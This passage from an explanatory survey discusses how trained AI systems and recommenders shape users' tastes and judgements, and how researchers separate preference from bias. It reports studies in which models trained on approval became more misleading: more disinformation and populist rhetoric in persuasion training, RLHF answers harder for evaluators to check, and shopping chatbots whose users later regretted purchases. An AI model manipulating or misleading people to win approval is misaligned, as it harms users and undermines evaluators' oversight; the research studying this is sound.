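Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on answers from before and after RLHF. The same people did worse on the answers from after training because those answers were harder to judge, not because RLHF had damaged the evaluators' abilities. The short time limits also matter, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too much to read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors, but few users spend an hour checking a chatbot's answer.

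### Models trained to win over an audience

Companies may also train models to please people who never talk to the models, such as customers reading an advertisement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

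The trained models won more comparisons than their original versions. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of comparisons on social media, and Llama won 54.9 per cent in the election task. Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
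| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten changes were for the worse, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. But the paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more uniform than it was. The reported 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation was Qwen's, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract also combines Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

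It isn't clear that the false claims caused the wins. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of false product claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, yet it won only 50.1 per cent of sales comparisons, about the same as before. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). This confirms that training on a simulated audience can make a pitch more appealing to humans, but not that people liked it because it was misleading. The simulated audience also had fixed personalities, so the model could only learn what already appealed to them.

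### Longer conversations and returning users

The experiments by Williams and colleagues barely test the prediction that long horizons favour influencing the user, because most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short conversations. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but not supported by these results.

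Each run also used a starting situation only once, so no simulated person returned in a later round with tastes that the earlier model had shaped. A longer simulation would need a rule for how people change between conversations, and the models of taste described earlier make opposite predictions about that. Studying real users would settle this better, but Williams and colleagues considered repeated deployment too costly and, in settings like these, possibly unethical.

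## Separating a person's own tastes from the policy's effect

A company that retrains its policy on feedback from returning users needs to know how much of that feedback results from earlier versions of the policy. It may be unable to work this out from its records, no matter how far back they go.

Suppose a music service measures a listener's taste for ambient music every week as a number x, where 0 means indifference. It then plays an amount u of ambient music in proportion to that taste. The taste follows a simple rule:

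x(t) = a x(t − 1) + b u(t − 1) + noise  
u(t) = c x(t)

Here a is the share of last week's taste that lasts by itself, b is what each unit of recommendations adds, and c is how strongly the service responds. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t) = (a + bc) x(t − 1) + noise,

so the service can learn only the sum a + bc.

Anna's taste does not depend on the recommendations (a = 0.9, b = 0), and Ben's partly does (a = 0.5, b = 0.4). While c is 1, both keep 0.9 of their taste from week to week, and no statistical test can tell their records apart. The difference shows only when the service changes its policy. The table ignores the noise and starts both tastes at 1.

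| Policy | Anna: share kept each week | Anna: taste after 5 weeks | Ben: share kept each week | Ben: taste after 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| c = 0 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| c = 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Knowing a and b separately is necessary for predicting the effect of a new policy or working out how much of Ben's taste the service caused, but not for forecasting what happens under the present policy.

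Varying c solves the problem. If the service halves c to 0.5, Anna still keeps 0.9 of her taste each week, but Ben keeps only 0.7. For Ben, a + b = 0.9 and a + 0.5b = 0.7, so b is 0.4 and a is 0.5. Control engineers call this *closed-loop identification*, which means learning how a system works while a controller is reacting to it. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (Battistelli and Tesi, 2015) shows that switching among a few fixed controllers can restore identifiability lost to feedback. With people, the service also has to rule out the effects of anything else that changed when it switched. If it halves c in June and Ben listens to less ambient music every summer, it will mistake the season's effect for its policy's effect. It can avoid this by switching back and forth, or by randomly choosing which listeners get which value of c.

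### Predicting from predictions

Anna and Ben's service always treats people with the same record in the same way. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the problem this creates for predictive models in general. In their setting, a person's outcome depends on both their features and the model's prediction. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the prediction depends only on the features, the bank never sees two borrowers with the same features and different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without such variation, called overlap, the data alone cannot identify the prediction's effect.

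Ignoring the effect does no harm until the company replaces its model. Suppose each unit of prediction raises the outcome by α. A model trained on data from the old predictor then makes an extra squared error under the new one, equal to

α² × (average squared difference between the old and new predictions).

If each extra star in a displayed prediction raises viewers' ratings by 0.2 stars, and the new predictions differ from the old by one star, the extra error is 0.04. Doubling the strength of the effect quadruples the extra error to 0.16. The extra error disappears at a performatively stable model, because retraining leaves the predictions unchanged, but the company still doesn't know α, the strength of the effect.

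Recording the old model's predictions and giving them to the new model as an input can make things worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this remedy, which they call *predicting from predictions*, on 200,000 census records with simulated effects of prediction added. When the old predictions depended only on the features, the new model attributed the whole outcome to the old prediction. It then made large errors under a different predictor, however weak the real effect was, and did worse than a model without that input.

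They identify three situations in which the method works. The simplest is when the predictions include some randomness, so that people with the same features get different predictions. A small amount was enough in their experiments, and noise that a company adds to protect privacy would also work. If the noise has a limited range, the results apply only to new models whose predictions stay within that range.

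The method can also work without randomness if the predictive model is *overparameterised*, meaning here that it is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the outcome is 2x plus 0.5 times the prediction, and the prediction is x² + x. The data then follow 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct relationship is a straight line can conclude that the x² term comes from the prediction. The prediction's effect is therefore 0.5, which leaves 2x as the direct relationship. But a direct relationship of 2.5x + 0.5x², with no effect of prediction, would produce the same data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think overparameterisation is a reasonable assumption for large modern models. It seems less safe for recommenders, because people's tastes may well be more complicated than the model that predicts them.

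The third situation is a model with discrete outputs, such as a video service that puts a film on a viewer's front page only if it predicts a rating of at least 4. Viewers with predictions of 3.99 and 4.01 have almost the same tastes, but only those at 4.01 see the film there. If 12 per cent of viewers just below the cut-off watch it and 20 per cent of those just above it do, the front page accounts for the extra 8 percentage points. This comparison, called a *regression discontinuity*, gives the effect near the cut-off. Extending it to viewers with predictions of 2 or 5 requires assuming that the front page adds the same amount whatever a person's tastes.

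All three methods require the company to have kept its old predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say is rare in standard datasets. The further a new model departs from the old one, the more the conclusions depend on assumptions, so they recommend changing models in small steps. Their analysis also assumes that predictions don't change people's features. That may be reasonable for a single loan decision, but the main feature a music service uses is a person's listening history, which its earlier recommendations helped to create.

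### Using outside events

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, follow the loop through time to measure the *steerability of consumption*, which is how much people's consumption changes when a platform changes its action. In the music example, one more unit of recommendations raises Ben's taste by 0.4 the following week and leaves Anna's unchanged. Their method uses *consumption shocks*, which are changes in consumption caused by something outside the loop, such as a jump in the price of bitcoin that leads people to watch videos about it. It does not need any randomness in the platform's behaviour.

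The platform must also be *responsive*. Roughly, shocks to consumption must affect its later actions through its previous action. Suppose a video service recommends u(t) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5u(t − 1) bitcoin videos, where x is the number of hours a viewer watched that week. It keeps half of the previous week's recommendations to avoid overreacting to a single week. Carla and Dan both start with no recommendations. Outside events lead Carla to watch four hours in the first week, and both of them to watch two hours in the second.

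| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: hours watched | 4 | 0 |
| Week 1: recommendations | 2 | 0 |
| Week 2: hours watched | 2 | 2 |
| Week 2: recommendations | 2 | 1 |
| Week 3: expected hours | 2a + 2b | 2a + b |

In the second week they watch the same amount, but Carla gets one more recommendation because of what she watched the week before. Any difference in the third week is therefore b, the effect of that recommendation. An analyst can find b from many such pairs even though the service follows a fixed formula.

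Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive periods and a responsive platform are enough to identify steerability from the second period and the one after it. One shock is not enough in general. Without a shock in the second week, each person's viewing that week would follow from the first week's viewing and recommendations, so Carla and Dan would not have reached the same number of hours by different routes. The method also depends on the platform's memory. If the service used u = 0.5x, both would get one recommendation in the second week, leaving nothing to compare. Anna and Ben's service has no such memory, so this method can't tell them apart either.

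A longer record can make up for a missing shock if all the relationships are linear. Suppose that a viewer with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 normally watches no bitcoin videos, but a news event leads them to watch ten hours in one week. By the service's formula, they get five recommendations. Leaving out noise, they watch seven hours the next week and get six recommendations, and in the third week they watch 5.9 hours. An analyst who doesn't know a and b can write

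7 = 10a + 5b  
5.9 = 7a + 6b

and solve for both. With the memoryless rule u = 0.5x, the second equation would be 4.9 = 7a + 3.5b, which is just the first multiplied by 0.7.

When a platform has many kinds of content, a single shock must eventually make recommendations of every kind vary independently, and a longer record gives it more time to do so. Cheng and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 kinds of content, where the platform's response to viewing covered only 80 independent directions. The effect of the platform's actions was not identifiable at the second step but was at the third.

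### How much history to include

This method assumes that next week's viewing depends only on this week's viewing and recommendations. Suppose instead that each hour Carla watched in the first week also adds a tenth of an hour in the third, because she is still curious about bitcoin. Her four hours would then add 0.4 hours to her lead over Dan, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. The analyst would conclude that recommendations have twice the effect they actually have.

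Cheng and colleagues reply that analysts can add long-term habits to the description of the person, for example by recording the share of past clicks in each category. This is sensible, but the more history an analyst includes, the harder it is to find two people with the same history and different recommendations.

They show the difficulty with avocado sales in two regions of the United States between 2015 and 2018. Price stands in for the platform's action, and sales for consumption. They classified every price and sales figure as high or low, and compared periods that had the same recent sales but different prices. For some sales histories, one of the two price levels never occurred.

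| Past periods of sales adjusted for | Share of data with no high price to compare | Share of data with no low price to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

With one past period, there are only two possible histories, and both prices follow each of them. The comparison suggests that a high price lowers sales by about 15 per cent. With nine past periods, 145 histories occurred in the data, and a high price never followed 73 of them, so the estimate is undefined. This happens even though each figure in a history takes only two values, and a record of someone's last nine songs has far more possible values.

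Cheng and colleagues conclude that a one-period history avoids the overlap problem while still describing reality accurately. The data support the claim about overlap better than the claim about accuracy. Their test for bias compares estimates from resampled data with estimates from the original data, but it uses the same length of history for both, so it can't detect the influence of earlier periods that both leave out. Such influences are the main concern for lasting changes in taste.

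### Random probes

A service that doesn't want to wait for outside events can create its own variation by adding a small random amount to each recommendation:

u(t) = c x(t) + probe.

The probe is unrelated to the listener's taste, so any later change that correlates with it is the effect of the recommendation. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) shows that adding outside signals of this kind can make whole networks of feedback loops identifiable.

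Estimating b from small probes takes a lot of data. Suppose the noise in Ben's taste has a standard deviation of 1 and the probes have a standard deviation of 0.5. To estimate b = 0.4 with a standard error of 0.04, the service needs 2,500 weekly observations. If the probes have a standard deviation of 0.1, it needs 62,500. Even 2,500 weeks is 48 years, so the service has to pool data from many listeners, which gives it their average b. If half of them are like Anna and half are like Ben, that average is 0.2, which is wrong for both groups.

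The service can't measure taste directly, so it may also have to infer it from ratings. *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) analyses the model that Hwang and colleagues used for hidden preferences. It proves that if the service chooses its recommendations at random, it can learn how the taste changes from one long run of ratings, without resetting the person's taste. Quadrupling the number of ratings halves the error. The service learns the hidden tastes only up to a change of coordinates, so it can predict how past recommendations will affect future ratings but can't identify which hidden number represents a taste for jazz, for example.

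The proof requires the influence of each recommendation to fade, and it requires many ratings from one person. With ten features per item and a memory of 20 recommendations, there are 2,000 numbers to estimate. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) treats changing preferences as one case in a wider class of systems, where an action can also change how the hidden state carries over from one step to the next.

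The same difficulty arises when people control devices with their bodies. In an experiment by Madduri and colleagues, people moved a cursor using electrical signals from their muscles, while the decoder that translated these signals into movement adapted to each person. The researchers divided each session into short windows and used linear regression to estimate how the person's muscle signals depended on the task. They took changes in this estimate as signs that the person was adapting.

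Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the estimate also depends on the cursor positions the person encounters, which change with the decoder. The estimate could therefore change even if the person doesn't. Waggoner also proves that a person can change while the estimate stays the same. For example, if someone reacts too strongly in the first half of a window and too weakly in the second, the regression can give the same result as it would for someone who reacts steadily throughout.

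But the theorem is only about the regression estimate. It doesn't imply that the data are uninformative, because the complete record of muscle signals would show that the first person's reactions changed halfway through the window.

Waggoner suggests three remedies: adding random probes to the decoder, assuming some structure for how the person's hidden state changes, and running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often. Probes would help separate the person's behaviour from the situations the decoder creates. Probes alone would not identify the person in the example, whose strong and weak reactions could still average out. To detect such a person, researchers would need shorter windows or an assumption about how quickly people change.

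### Forecasting a policy from old records

Companies often want to know how well a new policy would perform, even if they don't learn how it affects people's tastes. OPEN, an estimator by Chandak and colleagues, forecasts that performance from records of other policies. It works out the fixed rule of change in three steps.

Suppose the robot that wears out its motors by running chose at random each day whether to run or walk, and ran on 80 per cent of days. An engineer wants to know from the robot's records how well it would do if it always walked. OPEN first estimates what walking would have earned on each past day by reweighting the records, so that each day of walking counts five times and each day of running counts zero.

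Running caused most of the decline in these estimates, so OPEN reweights a second time to find how the reward from walking changes after a day of walking. This reweighting counts only pairs of consecutive walking days, which make up 4 per cent of all pairs, and gives each a weight of 25.

The third step deals with noise. Regressing each day's estimated performance on the previous day's gives the wrong rule, because random error in the input pulls the slope towards zero, and more data doesn't correct this. If performance really falls by 5 per cent a day, the slope should be 0.95. If the noise is as large as the signal, the regression gives about 0.48, as if the robot lost about half its performance every day.

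OPEN corrects this with an *instrumental variable*, a quantity related to the true input but not to the error in it. The instrument is the estimate from one day earlier. OPEN uses it to predict the noisy input, then puts the prediction into the regression in place of the noisy value. Chandak and colleagues prove that with linear rules, the estimated slope converges to the true one as the data grow.

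In simulations by OPEN's creators, its forecasts were generally less biased than those of a method that treats all change as external, but they sometimes varied widely when the environment changed fast. One reason is the weights, because if the robot made ten choices a day, all ten would match the walking policy on only one day in ten million. OPEN also gives no margin of error, and its creators write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

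OPEN needs overlap, so it doesn't work on logs from a service that never varies its choices. It also forecasts only the reward. If a policy got more clicks by giving listeners such as Ben a taste for ambient music, OPEN could predict the rise in clicks correctly without showing that the policy had changed anyone's taste.

### Four comparisons at Twitter

Many platforms let users turn features off, so an analyst could take the easier approach of comparing people who keep a feature with people who turn it off, adjusting for other differences between them. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) checked this approach against randomised experiments on millions of Twitter users.

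Milli and colleagues studied four Twitter features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, Twitter withheld the feature from a random control group and gave it by default to a treatment group, whose members could turn it off. Between 1 and 10 per cent of them did. Comparing the two groups gives the true effect on those who kept the feature. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the treatment group who had kept the feature with those who had turned it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do.

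| Feature | Outcome | Randomised experiment | Comparison of users' own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Time on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Emails | Time on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Algorithmic timeline | Time on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Quality filter | Blocks of strangers | Decrease | Decrease, but 2.5 to 5 times too large |

A simple difference in averages and three methods of adjustment all did badly. Two of the adjustment methods used 12 characteristics, such as account age and number of followers. The usual check did not reveal the problem, because the two groups looked similar on almost all of these characteristics after weighting.

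One possible explanation is that the people who change their settings are mostly heavy users. Suppose the algorithmic timeline adds two minutes to everyone's day. Without it, the people who turn it off would spend 50 minutes a day on Twitter and everyone else would spend 30. Comparing the two groups then gives 32 minutes with the timeline and 50 without it, so the timeline seems to reduce use by 18 minutes when it really adds two. Another explanation is that people turn off personalisation because they personally enjoy Twitter more without it. Milli and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

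They see a "Catch-22" in this. Platforms give users control partly because nobody has an adequate model of what users want, but adjusting for the differences between users who make different choices requires such a model.

These results don't refute all the methods above. Milli and colleagues exempt regression discontinuities and instrumental variables, which don't rely on listing every difference between people. The Twitter comparisons failed because users chose their own treatment, whereas a probe is assigned at random and a cut-off gives different treatment to people who are nearly the same. Still, the Twitter results show how badly a plausible method can fail even with millions of users and good data. Cheng and colleagues tested their method on avocado data and simulated data, not against an experiment on a platform, so it has yet to pass a comparable test.

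### A better match at Netflix

A method that uses the recommender's own randomness has passed such a test. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied about two million American Netflix users over 35 days. Their model scores every title for each user based on the user's tastes, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix shows some recommendations partly at random to learn from them, and the researchers used this variation to separate the bonus from the tastes.

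They then tested the model's predictions of where viewing goes when Netflix recommends a title less. The test used a five-week experiment that recommended some kinds of title more often and others less, with about a million users in each group. The predictions and the measured results had a correlation of 0.86.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. But people who get a recommendation are also likelier to enjoy the title. Zielnicki and colleagues divided the gap in viewing between users who get a recommendation for a title and average users who don't into three parts:

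- 51.3 per cent comes from *selection*, because Netflix recommends titles to people who would be likelier to watch them anyway;
- 41.9 per cent comes from *targeting*, because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix picks;
- 6.8 per cent comes from *exposure*, the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone.

This suggests that the recommender mostly finds people who suit a title, but it doesn't show that Netflix doesn't change their tastes. The model calculates a user's present tastes from what they have watched, and earlier recommendations influenced what they watched. If Netflix recommended crime dramas to someone last year and they came to love them, the model counts that as selection. The study therefore separates taste from the immediate effect of a recommendation, but not from the lasting effect of earlier ones. To measure that lasting effect, Netflix would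 have to vary its policy towards the same people for much longer.

### The cost of experimenting on users

Longer experiments raise harder questions of harm and consent. In 2014, researchers at Facebook reported that they had changed the emotional tone of users' news feeds to see whether this affected the users' moods. The study drew widespread criticism, and Milli and colleagues note that critics object in particular to how little consent online experiments require. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add that random treatment can harm people directly. To measure the effect of interest rates on default, a bank would have to charge randomly chosen borrowers a higher rate, which they say lending rules currently prevent.

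Researchers can study short-term effects with less additional experimentation on users, because platforms already vary their recommendations at random and test new versions all the time. The Netflix experiment changed what users saw about as much as the company's routine tests do. If platforms recorded which choices were random and what the alternatives were, researchers could learn more from this existing variation.

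Lasting changes in taste are harder to study safely, because the experiment has to risk causing them. One extra unit of ambient music raises Ben's taste for it by 0.4, and with c = 1, half of that increase takes more than six weeks to fade. This hardly matters for music, but a probe that exposes someone to extreme political content could have irreversible effects.

A company that skips the experiment and gives a new policy to everyone at once still influences its users, but without a comparison group it can't find out how. The objection to experiments is therefore strongest when they expose people to something the company would not otherwise show them, and weakest when they delay or reduce something it was about to give everyone.

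Researchers can also ask for consent without letting people choose their treatment. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users who agreed to be assigned a feed at random, so the two groups were comparable, unlike Twitter's self-selected groups. The results apply only to the kind of people who volunteer, and someone who distrusts the platform may never sign up, but this doesn't reverse the sign of the effect among those who took part.

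Outside auditors usually can't run such experiments without the platform's help. The method of Cheng and colleagues may be their most practical option, since they can look for weeks that follow a sudden news event. An auditor who knows how the platform chooses its actions can check whether it is responsive. It is harder to check whether last month's viewing still affects this week's, and an auditor who gets this wrong may conclude that the platform caused tastes people already had.

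## Separating what a person wants from how the person errs

Even if the music service has measured exactly how much its recommendations raised Ben's listening to ambient music, it doesn't know how they changed him. Ben may have come to like the music more. Or his tastes may be unchanged and his judgement worse, for example because he remembers the tracks that relaxed him and forgets the ones that bored him. He presses play equally often in both cases.

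### One record of behaviour, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The *planner* p is the way the person turns those values into actions, including every bias and mistake. The person's behaviour is p(R), the planner applied to the reward function. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help.

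Even this observer cannot work out R. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, namely one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. All of these accounts fit everything Ben does:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To hear music he enjoys | Fairly well, with some human weaknesses |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that serve no goal |
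| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid music he enjoys | Badly, in a way that defeats his goal |

Economists know a milder version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that infer preferences by assuming that people choose well, given their beliefs. Several reward functions can still explain the same choices, but observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different rules can determine the rewards up to a constant. Without the assumption that people choose well, all four accounts of Ben can fit his behaviour in the second environment too.

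### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account that fits the data, as scientists often do with theories, doesn't single out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. A program that produces the simplest account of Ben needs only a few extra instructions to calculate his behaviour, and a few more to turn that behaviour into the second or third account in the table. The fourth account differs from the first only by a minus sign on the goals and another on the planner, so it is almost exactly as simple.

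They also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the simplest one, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. A good objection is that any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must be long, so the sensible account could be long and still be the shortest.

If the objection is right, simplicity favours the sensible account, but not by much. Under the usual rule, each extra bit of program halves an account's probability. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the odds against the reversed account are about 1,000 to 1. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. And nothing Ben does can change the odds, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

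A recommender that only has to predict Ben's next click doesn't need to choose between these accounts. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting people in this way from finding out what they want in order to satisfy it.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to manipulation. Suppose an advertisement leads someone to act exactly as if they had a new goal. They could have the new goal and be pursuing it well, or they could still have the old goal and no longer be pursuing it. The second case would count as *overriding* the person's reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect overriding by measuring how badly the person's behaviour now serves R, but this works only after someone has decided what R is.

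### Identical choices by biased and unbiased users

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who updates their beliefs correctly, but on distorted outcomes. The user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds or fails at a fixed rate. A real success registers as a success with probability u, and a real failure registers as a success with probability v. The user learns by *Thompson sampling*, which means they keep a range of plausible success rates for each option, draw one rate at random from each range, and pick the option with the highest draw. They therefore choose each option in proportion to the chance, given their beliefs, that it is the best.

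Take four podcasts and a distortion of (0.75, 0.15). A podcast with a true success rate of μ appears to succeed at the rate

ν = 0.75μ + 0.15(1 − μ) = 0.15 + 0.6μ.

| Podcast | True success rate | Rate the user perceives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An unbiased user in a second world, where the podcasts really do succeed at the rates in the last column, has the same chance as the biased user of recording a success with any given podcast. If both start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to reach any given set of beliefs and make any given next choice for as long as they listen. An observer who sees only their choices therefore cannot tell them apart. A detection rule that wrongly flags 30 per cent of unbiased users also flags only 30 per cent of biased users, so it misses 70 per cent of them. Any such rule has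 an error rate of at least 50 per cent for one of the groups.

In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user were right half the time.

The second world could also be the first world after the listener's taste has changed, so that podcast C now satisfies them 51 per cent of the time instead of 60. The same choices can therefore result from a change in taste alone or from distorted judgement alone.

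The ambiguity is harmless if the service only needs to recommend the best podcast, because C is best in both columns. The order stays the same whenever u is greater than v. But Biechy and colleagues also test a distortion of (0.30, 0.80), which makes a failure more likely than a success to be seen as a success. With these four podcasts, the perceived rates would be 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.625. The user would come to prefer A, the podcast that serves them worst, and a service that relied on their choices would keep recommending it.

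Errors that fade are easier to handle than permanent ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. If a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, an observer can do nearly as well as that person by assuming that the latest choice is the best. The choices still don't reveal how good the rejected options are. If a permanent distortion reversed the person's ranking of the options, the same method would copy the mistake.

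A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to go for the larger reward, and so reveals their preference.

### A bias that strengthens itself

The distortion above stays the same whatever the user believes. With *confirmation bias*, people discount evidence against their beliefs, so the distortion grows with their confidence. In one version of the model, a user who expects an option to succeed with probability m notices a failure with probability (1 − m)² and otherwise mistakes it for a success. A user who expects success half the time notices a quarter of the failures, and one who expects it 90 per cent of the time notices 1 per cent.

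Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever. Each failure the user mistakes for a success raises their confidence, which makes the next failure harder to notice. After n apparent successes in a row, the user's remaining doubt is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the chance of noticing a failure is roughly proportional to 1/n². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.64, the user may never notice one. If the chance fell only as fast as 1/n, the sum would be infinite and the user would eventually notice. The proof also assumes the user initially doubts that any other option succeeds nearly every time, so that they become unlikely to try the others.

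In one simulation, four options succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. Users initially expected the first option to succeed 67 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of the 4,000 biased users were stuck on the first option. Compared with always choosing the best option, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users with the same starting beliefs. A service that records only choices can't distinguish a user who is stuck on an option from one who prefers it.

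### Exposing the bias with imposed failures

An observer can also detect this bias from its self-confirming pattern. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user loses confidence in it, while a strongly biased user becomes more confident. The table shows what happens to a user who initially expects the option to succeed 83 per cent of the time, when the next best option has an expected success rate of 38 per cent.

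| User | Expected success after 16 imposed failures |
|---|---|
| Unbiased, with little experience of the option | 23% |
| Biased, takes every failure for a success | 95% |
| Unbiased, with ten times as much experience | 66% |

Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of imposed failures can separate biased from unbiased users to any desired accuracy, if the biased users start out confident enough. In the example in the table's first two rows, their formula guarantees 90 per cent separation after 260 failures. In simulations, the test classified 95 per cent of users correctly after only 16. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users faced only 9.6 failures on average because they soon switched to something else.

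These short tests involve an extreme bias. With the settings used, a biased user initially notices about one failure in 3,600. The guarantee would still hold for a user who notices about one in 390. When the user notices one in nine, forcing the choices still worked after 24 rounds, but the gentler version did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

The test also requires the observer to know how much experience the user has. The third user in the table is unbiased but has good reason to stay with the option after 16 failures, so a test designed for inexperienced users would classify them as biased.

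Imposed failures cannot reveal some fixed distortions. If v is zero, biased and unbiased users both record every failure as a failure, and their choices remain identical. In the podcast example v is 0.15, so after 20 imposed failures the biased user has recorded three successes on average and the unbiased user none. That difference could show in their choices, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how long such a test would need to be.

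They also leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, since their impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions. Their observer never sees outcomes or ratings because, they argue, true outcomes are usually unavailable and relying on users' feedback could encourage sycophancy. But many real services have such data, and it could help distinguish between some explanations that fit the same choices equally well.

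### A language model as observer and as user

In an appendix, Biechy and colleagues test whether a small language model, Qwen3-4B, can detect biased users from written records of their choices. Without interventions, it was right between 48.8 and 50.7 per cent of the time. When the records included interventions, in the form of forced choices and imposed failures, its accuracy rose to 68 per cent. Its confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers, because it ranked users well but chose a poor cutoff for calling them biased. At best, a randomly chosen biased user had a 92 per cent chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one.

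The same model also played the user. It read a history that led it to expect success, then received a failure and had to report the outcome. The more confident it was, the more often it reported the failure as a success, up to 35 per cent of the time. It always reported real successes correctly.

This resembles confirmation bias, but it is weak evidence for the trap. The trap requires strong suppression of failures, but in the curve that Biechy and colleagues fitted to these reports, suppression that strong begins only above 95 per cent confidence, the highest level they tested. The experiment also provides little evidence about people, who may misjudge outcomes for different reasons and to different degrees.

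### Evidence beyond choices

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests he may hold the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want to win money and think Bob is unlikely to have that hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has it. Seeing what she does when she knows his cards would normally show which explanation is right, but only if we assume she acts sensibly once she knows the facts.

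If we assume we know what a person wants, we can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players which assumes that servers want to win the game. Given that goal and some assumptions about how the chances of success vary, we can infer from where players serve how likely they think each serve is to succeed. But a wrong assumption about goals can fit people's choices perfectly and still lead to wrong predictions about what they will do when circumstances change.

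The service could measure a fixed distortion by having the listener rate podcasts whose outcomes it already knows. If the listener labels 75 of 100 known successes and 15 of 100 known failures as successes, the service learns u and v. It can then convert podcast C's perceived rate of 0.51 back into (0.51 − 0.15)/(0.75 − 0.15) = 0.60. This works if success is a matter of fact, such as whether a podcast answered a question correctly. If success means that the listener enjoyed the podcast, the service has no independent record to compare with the listener's answer.

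Judgements can also change when people learn the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot and assigned them requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. One chatbot had learned from ratings given straight after a conversation. The other had learned from ratings given after the raters, played by a language model, saw a simulated outcome of the purchase.

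| How the chatbot was trained | Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Rating afterwards | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

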